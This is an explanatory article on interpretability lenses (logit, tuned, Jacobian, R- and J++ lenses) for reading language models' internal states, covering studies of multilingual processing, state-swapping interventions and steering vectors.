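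How much English appears also depends on the method. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied three methods to the same states: the logit lens, the tuned lens, and a comparison of each state with typical states for text in each language. The logit lens showed the most English. In the third quarter of Llama-3.1's network, it still showed a strong English signal, while the comparison of states already favored the language of the task. In Apertus-8B, a more multilingual model, all three methods showed little English in the late layers. The tuned lens can't determine whether there is an English stage, because training it to match the final output could remove signs of a real one, as Wendler and colleagues had warned. Bayazit and colleagues made no interventions and say they can't tell which method is right.

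### Moving states between translations

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested the idea of shared concepts by copying states from one run of Llama-2 7B into another. One prompt asked for the German word for "book" in Italian, and the other asked for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. They copied the state at the last position from the first run into the second, one layer at a time:

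| Layer of the copied state | Output of the second run |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

At the last position, the output language takes effect in earlier layers than the concept does. By the layers where the concept arrives in Llama-2 and the lens shows an English word, the state already contains information that makes the model answer in another language, which the English word does not reflect.

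Dumas and colleagues then averaged the states for one concept over prompts with five input languages, none of them English, and inserted the average at the position of the word to translate. This raised the probability of the correct Chinese word, while averaging over different prompts in one pair of languages did not. If each language had its own version of the concept, averaging across languages should have produced a confused mixture. They found the same improvement in several other models, including Mistral 7B and Aya 23 8B.

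This is good evidence that the languages share a representation, but it doesn't establish that the representation is neutral. Averaging would work just as well if Llama-2 turned all five words into the English "book". English words with two unrelated meanings, such as "bank", could help distinguish these possibilities, since a model that passed through the English word should sometimes confuse the two meanings.

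In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) used whole sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another. They copied the last state of the prompt from the good run into the bad one. In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, a state from a prompt asking for English switched the output to English from layer 15 or 16, whether or not the state came from the same sentence.

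The content of the text appeared one layer later. On a reading test, copying a state from a run with the correct answer gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Copying states from a different question never raised accuracy above about 25%, which is chance. Languages other than English mostly took effect only at layers 22 to 24. They also affected fewer outputs, ranging from 44% between Khmer and Chinese to 8% between Ukrainian and Russian. Qian and Scherrer found the same order in Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

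They describe the early stage as a default to English. But the states that switched the output to English came from prompts that asked for English, so the switch shows that a request for English takes effect earlier than most other requests, not that a request for Chinese passes through an English stage. Even this early effect may depend on the task, since Italian took effect at layer 12 of 32 when Dumas and colleagues used single words.

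On balance, the interventions are better evidence for concepts shared across languages, with a bias towards English, than for literal translation into English. The strength of the bias depends on the model's training data.

### Decodable and used

The lens tests whether a token can be decoded from a state, not whether later layers use that token. The dispute depends on this distinction, which is easy to miss. *PatchLens* (2026), a tool for explaining these methods to non-experts, warns that later layers may overwrite a highly ranked token, and that information the model relies on may never rank highly.

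The same decoded word can also play different roles at different positions. *MicroLens* (2026) examines prompts that lead from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, as from Dallas to Texas to Austin. "Texas" is decodable both at the position of "Dallas" and at the end of the prompt. Replacing "Texas" with "California" in the intermediate state at "Dallas" makes the model answer "Sacramento", so the model uses the state's name there to find the capital. The same replacement at the end of the prompt makes the model name a state instead of a capital, so the model no longer uses the state's name to find the capital at that position.

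In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) separated the two claims more sharply. They studied looped transformers, which apply the same few layers repeatedly. Each input names a starting entity and a list of relations. Each relation leads from one entity to the next, and the model has to give the last entity in the chain. Training covered chains of up to 11 steps and rewarded only the final answer.

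In one of Liang and colleagues' two designs, the lens showed each intermediate entity at the position of the relation that leads to it. On chains of 14 steps, entities within the trained range reached peak probabilities of 0.95 to 1.00, and the first two beyond it reached 0.90 to 0.92. The researchers then replaced the state at the fifth relation with one from a chain that had the same relations but a different starting entity. In 73% of 64 cases, the final answer changed to the one that followed from the inserted entity, so in this case the lens had found something the model uses.

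But the same entity can remain decodable after it has stopped being useful. Liang and colleagues moved the state for the second entity to later positions, either when the model had just computed it (fresh) or after further passes through the layers (aged). They then scored how well the model applied the next relation to it:

| State of the second entity | Score for the next step |
|---|---|
| Fresh | 0.650 |
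| Aged | 0.038 |
| Aged, with one direction added | 0.698 |
| Fresh, with the same direction subtracted | 0.031 |

The aged state still decoded to the correct entity 96.9% of the time. The added direction, an average difference between fresh and aged states, also worked at positions and chain lengths beyond those seen in training. It therefore acts more like a marker of whether the layers can still work with an entity than like the entity's identity. A lens that checks only which entity ranks first would show almost no difference between a state the model can use and one it can't.

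In the other design, a similar direction controlled whether the model could select a relation. Replacing a relation's state with the one from after the model had used it lowered accuracy on that step to 9.4%. Adding the direction restored accuracy to its normal level of 93.8%, while adding a random direction of the same length had no effect.

Some models also answered correctly even though the lens gave no clear intermediate readings. One task repeatedly multiplies a number by a given factor, adds 1 and takes the remainder after division by 50. Some models solved longer problems than they had trained on, although the lens recovered the early results only weakly. The models may not have needed the exact results. If the next factor is 10, for example, both 3 and 8 lead to 31, so the rest of the computation does not need to distinguish them. When the lens fails to find an expected intermediate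 result, the model may have stored it in other coordinates or computed the answer without it.

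## Lenses fitted to the model

If a model stores an intermediate result in different coordinates from those of W_U, the logit lens can miss it or show the wrong token. Researchers have therefore tried translating each state into the final layer's coordinates before multiplying it by W_U. The two main methods are the tuned lens, which learns the translation by matching the model's output, and the Jacobian lens, which calculates it from the effects of small changes to the state.

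### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues gave each layer ℓ its own matrix A_ℓ and offset b_ℓ:

tuned(h_ℓ) = norm(h_ℓ A_ℓ + b_ℓ) W_U

The matrix can correct for changed coordinates, and the offset stands in for what the remaining layers add on average. The model's own normalization and W_U stay fixed.

Training starts from the logit lens, with A_ℓ as the identity matrix. It minimizes the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's distribution, averaged over a sample of text. The target is the model's own prediction rather than the actual next token, so training doesn't reward the lens for predicting text better than the model does. Training took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each.

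In the three-token example whose last layer flips the sign of the second coordinate, the logit lens read the state (1, 1) as "shoes" although the model was about to predict "York". A tuned lens would learn an offset of zero and a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, −1). The matrix turns (1, 1) into (1, −1), so the lens gives "York" a probability of 84%, as the model does.

The tuned lens was a large improvement over the logit lens on real models. It had lower perplexity in models with up to 20 billion parameters. In GPT-Neo-2.7B it gave plausible predictions in the layers where the logit lens had failed, and it removed most of the logit lens's bias. A translation fitted to one layer also worked on nearby layers with only a modest loss.

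### Does the model use the same directions?

A fitted map could rely on patterns in the states that the model itself ignores. Belrose and colleagues checked this with two interventions.

For the first, they searched for the direction whose removal changed the lens's output most, then for the next such direction at right angles to it, and so on. They removed a direction by setting the state's component along it to its average value. They then removed the same directions from the states of Pythia 410M at layer 18 and ran the remaining layers. The effects on the model and on the lens had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model.

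The second intervention tested whether the lens's and the model's outputs also change in the same way. The researchers replaced a state's components along the ten most important directions with those from another text. In Pythia 160M, the resulting changes in the lens's probabilities matched those in the model's better in later layers, and somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

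These tests count against a lens that relies on irrelevant directions, but they can't detect one that outputs a prediction the model hasn't computed yet. Suppose a direction stands for "France" at layer 18, and the lens translates it as "Paris" because that is what the model will eventually output. Removing the direction would lower the probability of "Paris" in both the lens's output and the model's. The lens would pass both tests while misrepresenting what layer 18 contains.

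### Reading ahead

The main objection to a fitted linear map is that it can perform a step that later layers have yet to perform, though it can't add facts about the text that are missing from the state.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) gives examples from Claude Sonnet 4.5. On one prompt, the model works out "Mars" before answering "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network. The logit lens showed "Mars" before "red", though only in the upper layers. On a prompt that asked for a rhyme, the tuned lens mostly showed whitespace, which was the correct next token but revealed nothing about the rhyme.

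A separate experiment suggests how much a linear map can contribute. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six language models long sequences of letters from hidden Markov models, random processes driven by a state the observer can't see. They trained tuned lenses on the true probabilities of the next letter instead of the model's output. For most combinations of model and process, a lens, which is an affine map followed by W_U, predicted the next letter more accurately than the model did. The original training objective rewards a lens for reaching the model's answer early, but not for doing better than the model.

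### The Jacobian lens, step by step

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues wanted to find what a state disposes the model to say, now or later in the text. (The "global workspace" in their title is a theory of consciousness from neuroscience, and the lens doesn't depend on it.) They calculate the lens as follows:

1. Run the model on a text and choose a layer ℓ and a position t.
2. For t and every later position t′, calculate the derivative of the final state at t′ with respect to the state at layer ℓ and position t. This is a d × d matrix, called a Jacobian. Its entry in row a and column b says how fast coordinate b of the final state changes as coordinate a of the intermediate state changes.
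3. Average these matrices over all pairs of positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, drawn from material like the model's training data.

The result is one matrix per layer:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_(L,t′) / ∂h_(ℓ,t) over texts and positions t′ ≥ t

The reading then uses the model's own normalization and output table:

jacobian(h_ℓ) = norm(h_ℓ J_ℓ) W_U

The Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens when J_ℓ is the identity matrix. In the example with the reversed coordinate, the derivative has rows (1, 0) and (0, −1), so the Jacobian lens makes the same correction as the tuned lens.

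A derivative describes the effect of small changes, but the lens multiplies it by the whole state. The reading is therefore an extrapolation that assumes the average effect of a small change also holds for a change as large as the whole state.

Including later positions matters because a model often retrieves information well before using it. Neel Nanda's *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026), written at Anthropic's invitation, gives an example. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball" at the word "Jordan", although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. A lens fitted only to the next token is therefore unlikely to show it.

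### Regression and differentiation

The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens both multiply the state by a matrix, but the matrices can differ, as a small example shows. The example omits normalization and the fitted offset, and its output vectors are (1, 0) for "France", (−1, 0) for "Japan", (0, 1) for "Paris" and (0, −1) for "Tokyo". The intermediate state is (1, 0) in texts about France and (−1, 0) in texts about Japan. A later layer adds (0, 3) if the first coordinate is positive and (0, −3) if it is negative, so the final states are (1, 3) and (−1, −3).

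| Lens | What (1, 0) becomes | Logit of "France" | Logit of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Fitted map | (1, 3) | 1 | 3 |
| Derivative | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |

The fitted map reproduces the final states exactly, so it shows "Paris" before the model has looked up the capital. The derivative shows "France", because a small change in the first coordinate doesn't alter the 3 that the later layer adds.

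However, differentiation doesn't always prevent reading ahead. If the later layer instead added three times the first coordinate, the final states would be the same, but the derivative would now also turn (1, 0) into (1, 3). Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues cite work by Hernandez and colleagues in which a derivative averaged over a few examples of one relation turned "Miles Davis" into "trumpet". The Jacobian lens averages over unrelated texts, which should weaken such steps. The model might go from France to its capital in one text and to its language in another, but it tends to mention France in both.

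### How the three lenses compare

To compare the lenses, the Anthropic team assembled six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out a known concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The prompts covered two-step facts, word associations, translation, arithmetic, rhymes and typing errors. The team scored each lens by how high the concept ranked in its list, using the layer where the concept ranked highest.

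The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. It beat the logit lens modestly on two-step facts and associations and substantially on the others. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing for associations and rhymes, where the researchers took the reading at a period or a line break. The researchers chose tasks with hidden steps, so the comparison favors a lens designed to show them. But the tuned lens agreed most with the model's next-token prediction at every depth, and the Jacobian lens agreed least through most of the network.

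What the lenses show depends on depth:

| Depth in Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Jacobian lens | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | noise | noise | mostly determined by the offset |
| About 38–58% | intermediate concepts | mostly fragments | often the eventual output |
| About 62–92% | intermediate concepts | increasingly the same concepts | often the eventual output |
| Last few layers | next token | next token | next token |

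The noise in the first third of the layers has two possible explanations. The early layers may not yet contain anything the model could express in words, or the average derivative may be inaccurate for layers so far from the output. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues say they don't know which is right.

### Swapping an intermediate fact

The researchers also tested whether the model uses the concepts in these readings by editing its state. For each token, the Jacobian lens defines a direction in the state, J_ℓ u_t, where u_t is the token's column of W_U. The researchers replaced one concept with another by swapping the state's coordinates along the two directions. If a state has coordinates 3 for "spider" and 1 for "ant", the swap makes them 1 and 3 and leaves everything at right angles to both directions unchanged.

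On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", this swap changed the top answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step prompts, similar swaps produced the answer that fits the new concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Directions from the logit lens and the tuned lens worked considerably less often.

The same swap should also work for different questions. Replacing France with China changed the capital, the language and the continent that the model gave. But across countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and 101 succeeded at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that were weakly present along their directions before the swap.

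The researchers also tested whether these directions affected the answer more than the rest of the state did. They built another vector for each intermediate concept by averaging states, without using the lens, and split it into its best approximation from 25 of the lens's directions and a remainder. The approximation accounted for only about 10–15% of the vector's variance, but swapping it gave the expected answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the lens coordinates for the concept were held fixed. Most of the effect on the answer therefore came through a small part of the state that W_U helps to identify.

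The Jacobian lens doesn't always show what the model uses. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readings about equally often whatever the task. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" made the model name a French author instead of a Spanish-language one, but the model still wrote Spanish when asked to continue the passage. In another test, the model broke lines at about the right width while continuing a text, but numbers appeared in the readings only when a question required it to count the characters.

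### Is "France" just part of "Paris"?

The swaps might succeed without the model taking two steps. Nanda's review considers the possibility that the output vector for "Paris" is roughly the vector for "France" plus a general direction for capitals. The model could then work out "French" and "capital" separately and add them.

In two dimensions, let "France" be (1, 0), "China" (−1, 0), "Paris" (1, 1) and "Beijing" (−1, 1). A state of (1, 1) gives "Paris" the highest logit. Swapping "France" for "China" changes the state to (−1, 1), and the model outputs "Beijing" without looking up China's capital. But swapping "Paris" for "Beijing" makes the same change, so under this explanation both swaps should work equally well at every layer.

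In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept (the country) took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer (the capital), which suggests that the model uses the country before it has the capital. The order was similar in arithmetic. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the reading showed 21, then 42, then 49. Similarity between output vectors wouldn't explain that order, and a separate intervention showed that the values affect the answer at the same depths where they appear in the reading.

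However, when Nanda and two colleagues repeated the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps worked about equally well for some of the prompts Nanda examined. Nanda still considers the two-step explanation more likely, and finds the other examples harder to reconcile with the rival explanation. In one, replacing the planned rhyme "fight" with "light" also changed the word before it, from "coming" to "morning". The rival explanation may therefore hold for some facts in some models, but it can't account for all the results.

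### Criticisms and replications

Most of the Jacobian lens's measured gain over the logit lens came from counting effects on future tokens, although its name suggests that the gain comes from the derivatives. Nanda points out that when the Anthropic team restricted the lens to a single position, it did only slightly better than the logit lens in their tests. The tests may understate the value of the derivatives, because a lens gets credit for finding a concept in any layer, and the logit lens can often do as well in later layers. The Anthropic team reports that the single-position version was still easier to read than the logit lens in earlier layers.

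A small independent replication on GPT-2 small favored the logit lens over the Jacobian lens. On 60 new prompts, it recorded how highly each lens ranked the token that the model predicted next. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested, and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. This conflicts with the Anthropic results less than it seems to, because the Jacobian lens was weakest at next-token agreement there too. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, and the replication didn't look for hidden intermediate concepts.

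But the replication also scored the tokens one to five places further on, where the Jacobian lens should have done better, and the logit lens still outperformed it. Noise was part of the problem. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each text when computing the derivatives improved the typical rank in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, which was still far worse than the logit lens. The method may also need a larger model. *The Jacobian lens*, an online tutorial, reports that the method outperformed the logit lens on a model with 0.8 billion parameters, but both lenses scored close to zero on the two hardest sets of prompts.

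The method needs little data. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found that ten texts were enough to beat both older lenses, and Nanda's group used 25 on Qwen. Each text requires one backward pass per coordinate of the final state, so using fewer texts saves a lot of computation.

### The R-lens and the J++ lens

Two later versions try to remove the noise. *R-lens* (2026) changes how the calculation passes backwards through the layers. It borrows from layerwise relevance propagation, which traces an output back to its causes using fixed rules instead of exact derivatives. *R-lens* reports clearer readings in early layers and finds some relevant concepts that the Jacobian lens misses. If so, at least some of the noise in early layers came from the method rather than the model.

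The J++ lens is designed to handle positions in a text whose very noisy derivatives spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sort the states at each layer into clusters, average the derivatives within each cluster, and combine these averages using learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. They also use the R-lens's backward calculation and filter out tokens that appear for no good reason. The result is still one matrix per layer, and in their tests it found intermediate concepts more reliably than either predecessor.

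The October 2026 update that announced the J++ lens describes its results as preliminary, like those shared at a lab meeting. The lens's learned weights also bring back some of the fitting that the Jacobian lens avoided. They can only select among average derivatives, so they have much less freedom than a tuned lens, but the selection still depends on what the designers count as a good reading.

### Vectors that steer but can't be read

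The strongest challenge to reading states through W_U comes from vectors whose effect on the model is known. A function vector represents a task, such as naming a country's capital. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (April 2026), Nadaf computed such vectors by taking the average state over prompts that demonstrate a task and subtracting the average over prompts that don't. Adding the vector to a state can make the model perform the task without any examples.

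Adding the vector for capitals at layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B gave the right answer in 88% of cases. Without the vector, the logit lens placed the answer's first token among its top ten in at most 5.6% of cases at any layer, and a tuned lens did no better. Across 12 tasks and six models, Nadaf lists 14 task-model combinations in which steering worked but the logit lens failed. The tuned lens also failed in 13 of them (93%).

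These figures are not quite enough to show that the lenses miss something the model uses. The main test applies the lenses to prompts run without the vector, so it measures whether the answer was readable before the intervention. Nadaf's tuned lens is also much weaker than the original. It can rescale and shift each coordinate separately but can't mix them, and Nadaf fitted it to the final state rather than to the model's output probabilities. If a model stored "York" along one coordinate in the middle layers and another in the final layer, this lens couldn't correct for the change.

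Differences in scoring may also explain part of the gap. The logit lens did best on capitals at layer 32, the model's last, where the lens simply gives the model's own output. Even there, the right capital ranked in the top ten for only 5.6% of countries, which is surprisingly low for a model of this size. The lens test required the answer's first token immediately, while the steering test accepted the answer anywhere in up to five generated tokens. When Nadaf applied the logit lens after adding the vector, the score for capitals still reached only 7.8%, although the steered model mostly answered correctly.

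A small nonlinear network trained to read the states did better. It closed five of the ten gaps Nadaf tested it on, including capitals, where its top ten included the answer in 39.6% of cases. That was 27 percentage points more than a control network trained on shuffled answers. But such a network could be computing the capital from the country rather than reading it from the states, a weakness it shares with the tuned lens.

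The projections of the function vectors themselves are better evidence. Even for tasks where steering worked more than 90% of the time, multiplying the vector by W_U gave an incoherent list of tokens, including fragments such as "deo" and "aber". The vector for capitals has to work for every country, so we shouldn't expect "Paris" on its list. It apparently changes what the later layers do with the country already in the text. An analyst who judged the vector by its token list would wrongly conclude that it does nothing useful. The Jacobian lens would be a fairer test because it takes later layers into account, but Nadaf didn't try it.

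### How much of a reading comes from W_U?

The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens both put a matrix before W_U. Comparing their token directions with those of the logit lens shows roughly how much that matrix changes the directions.

In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens's directions had a cosine of about 0.9 with the columns of W_U. Its readings differed from the logit lens's almost entirely because of the offset b_ℓ, which is the same for every text, and the difference nearly disappeared when Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues removed the offset. The tuned lens's better predictions in these layers therefore come from the model's general output tendencies and reveal almost nothing about the particular text. In later layers, the matrix contributes more, including the associations that let the lens read ahead.

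In the early layers, the Jacobian lens's directions are nearly at right angles to the columns of W_U, and its readings are noise. Between 38% and 58% of the way through the model, the average cosine between a token's lens direction and its column of W_U rises from near zero to about 0.7. At 0.7, about half of the direction's squared length lies along the column, and the other half comes from the average effect of the later layers. In the last few layers the cosine approaches 1, so the readings come almost entirely from W_U. These shares are rough because an offset common to all the columns could raise the average cosine.

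Whichever matrix a lens applies first, it outputs a list of single tokens. "Prompt injection", for example, can appear only as the separate words "prompt" and "injection", and a concept without a short name may not appear at all. Nanda's group found that in Qwen, ambiguous sentences, such as an isolated line of verse, often brought up a Chinese token meaning "what does it mean". Steering against this token and three related ones made the model worse at identifying the kind of text it was given. Nanda suspects that English-language models have a similar concept, but a single-token lens can't show it if their vocabulary has no token for it. The Anthropic team has begun to derive directions for whole phrases, which would ease this limitation.
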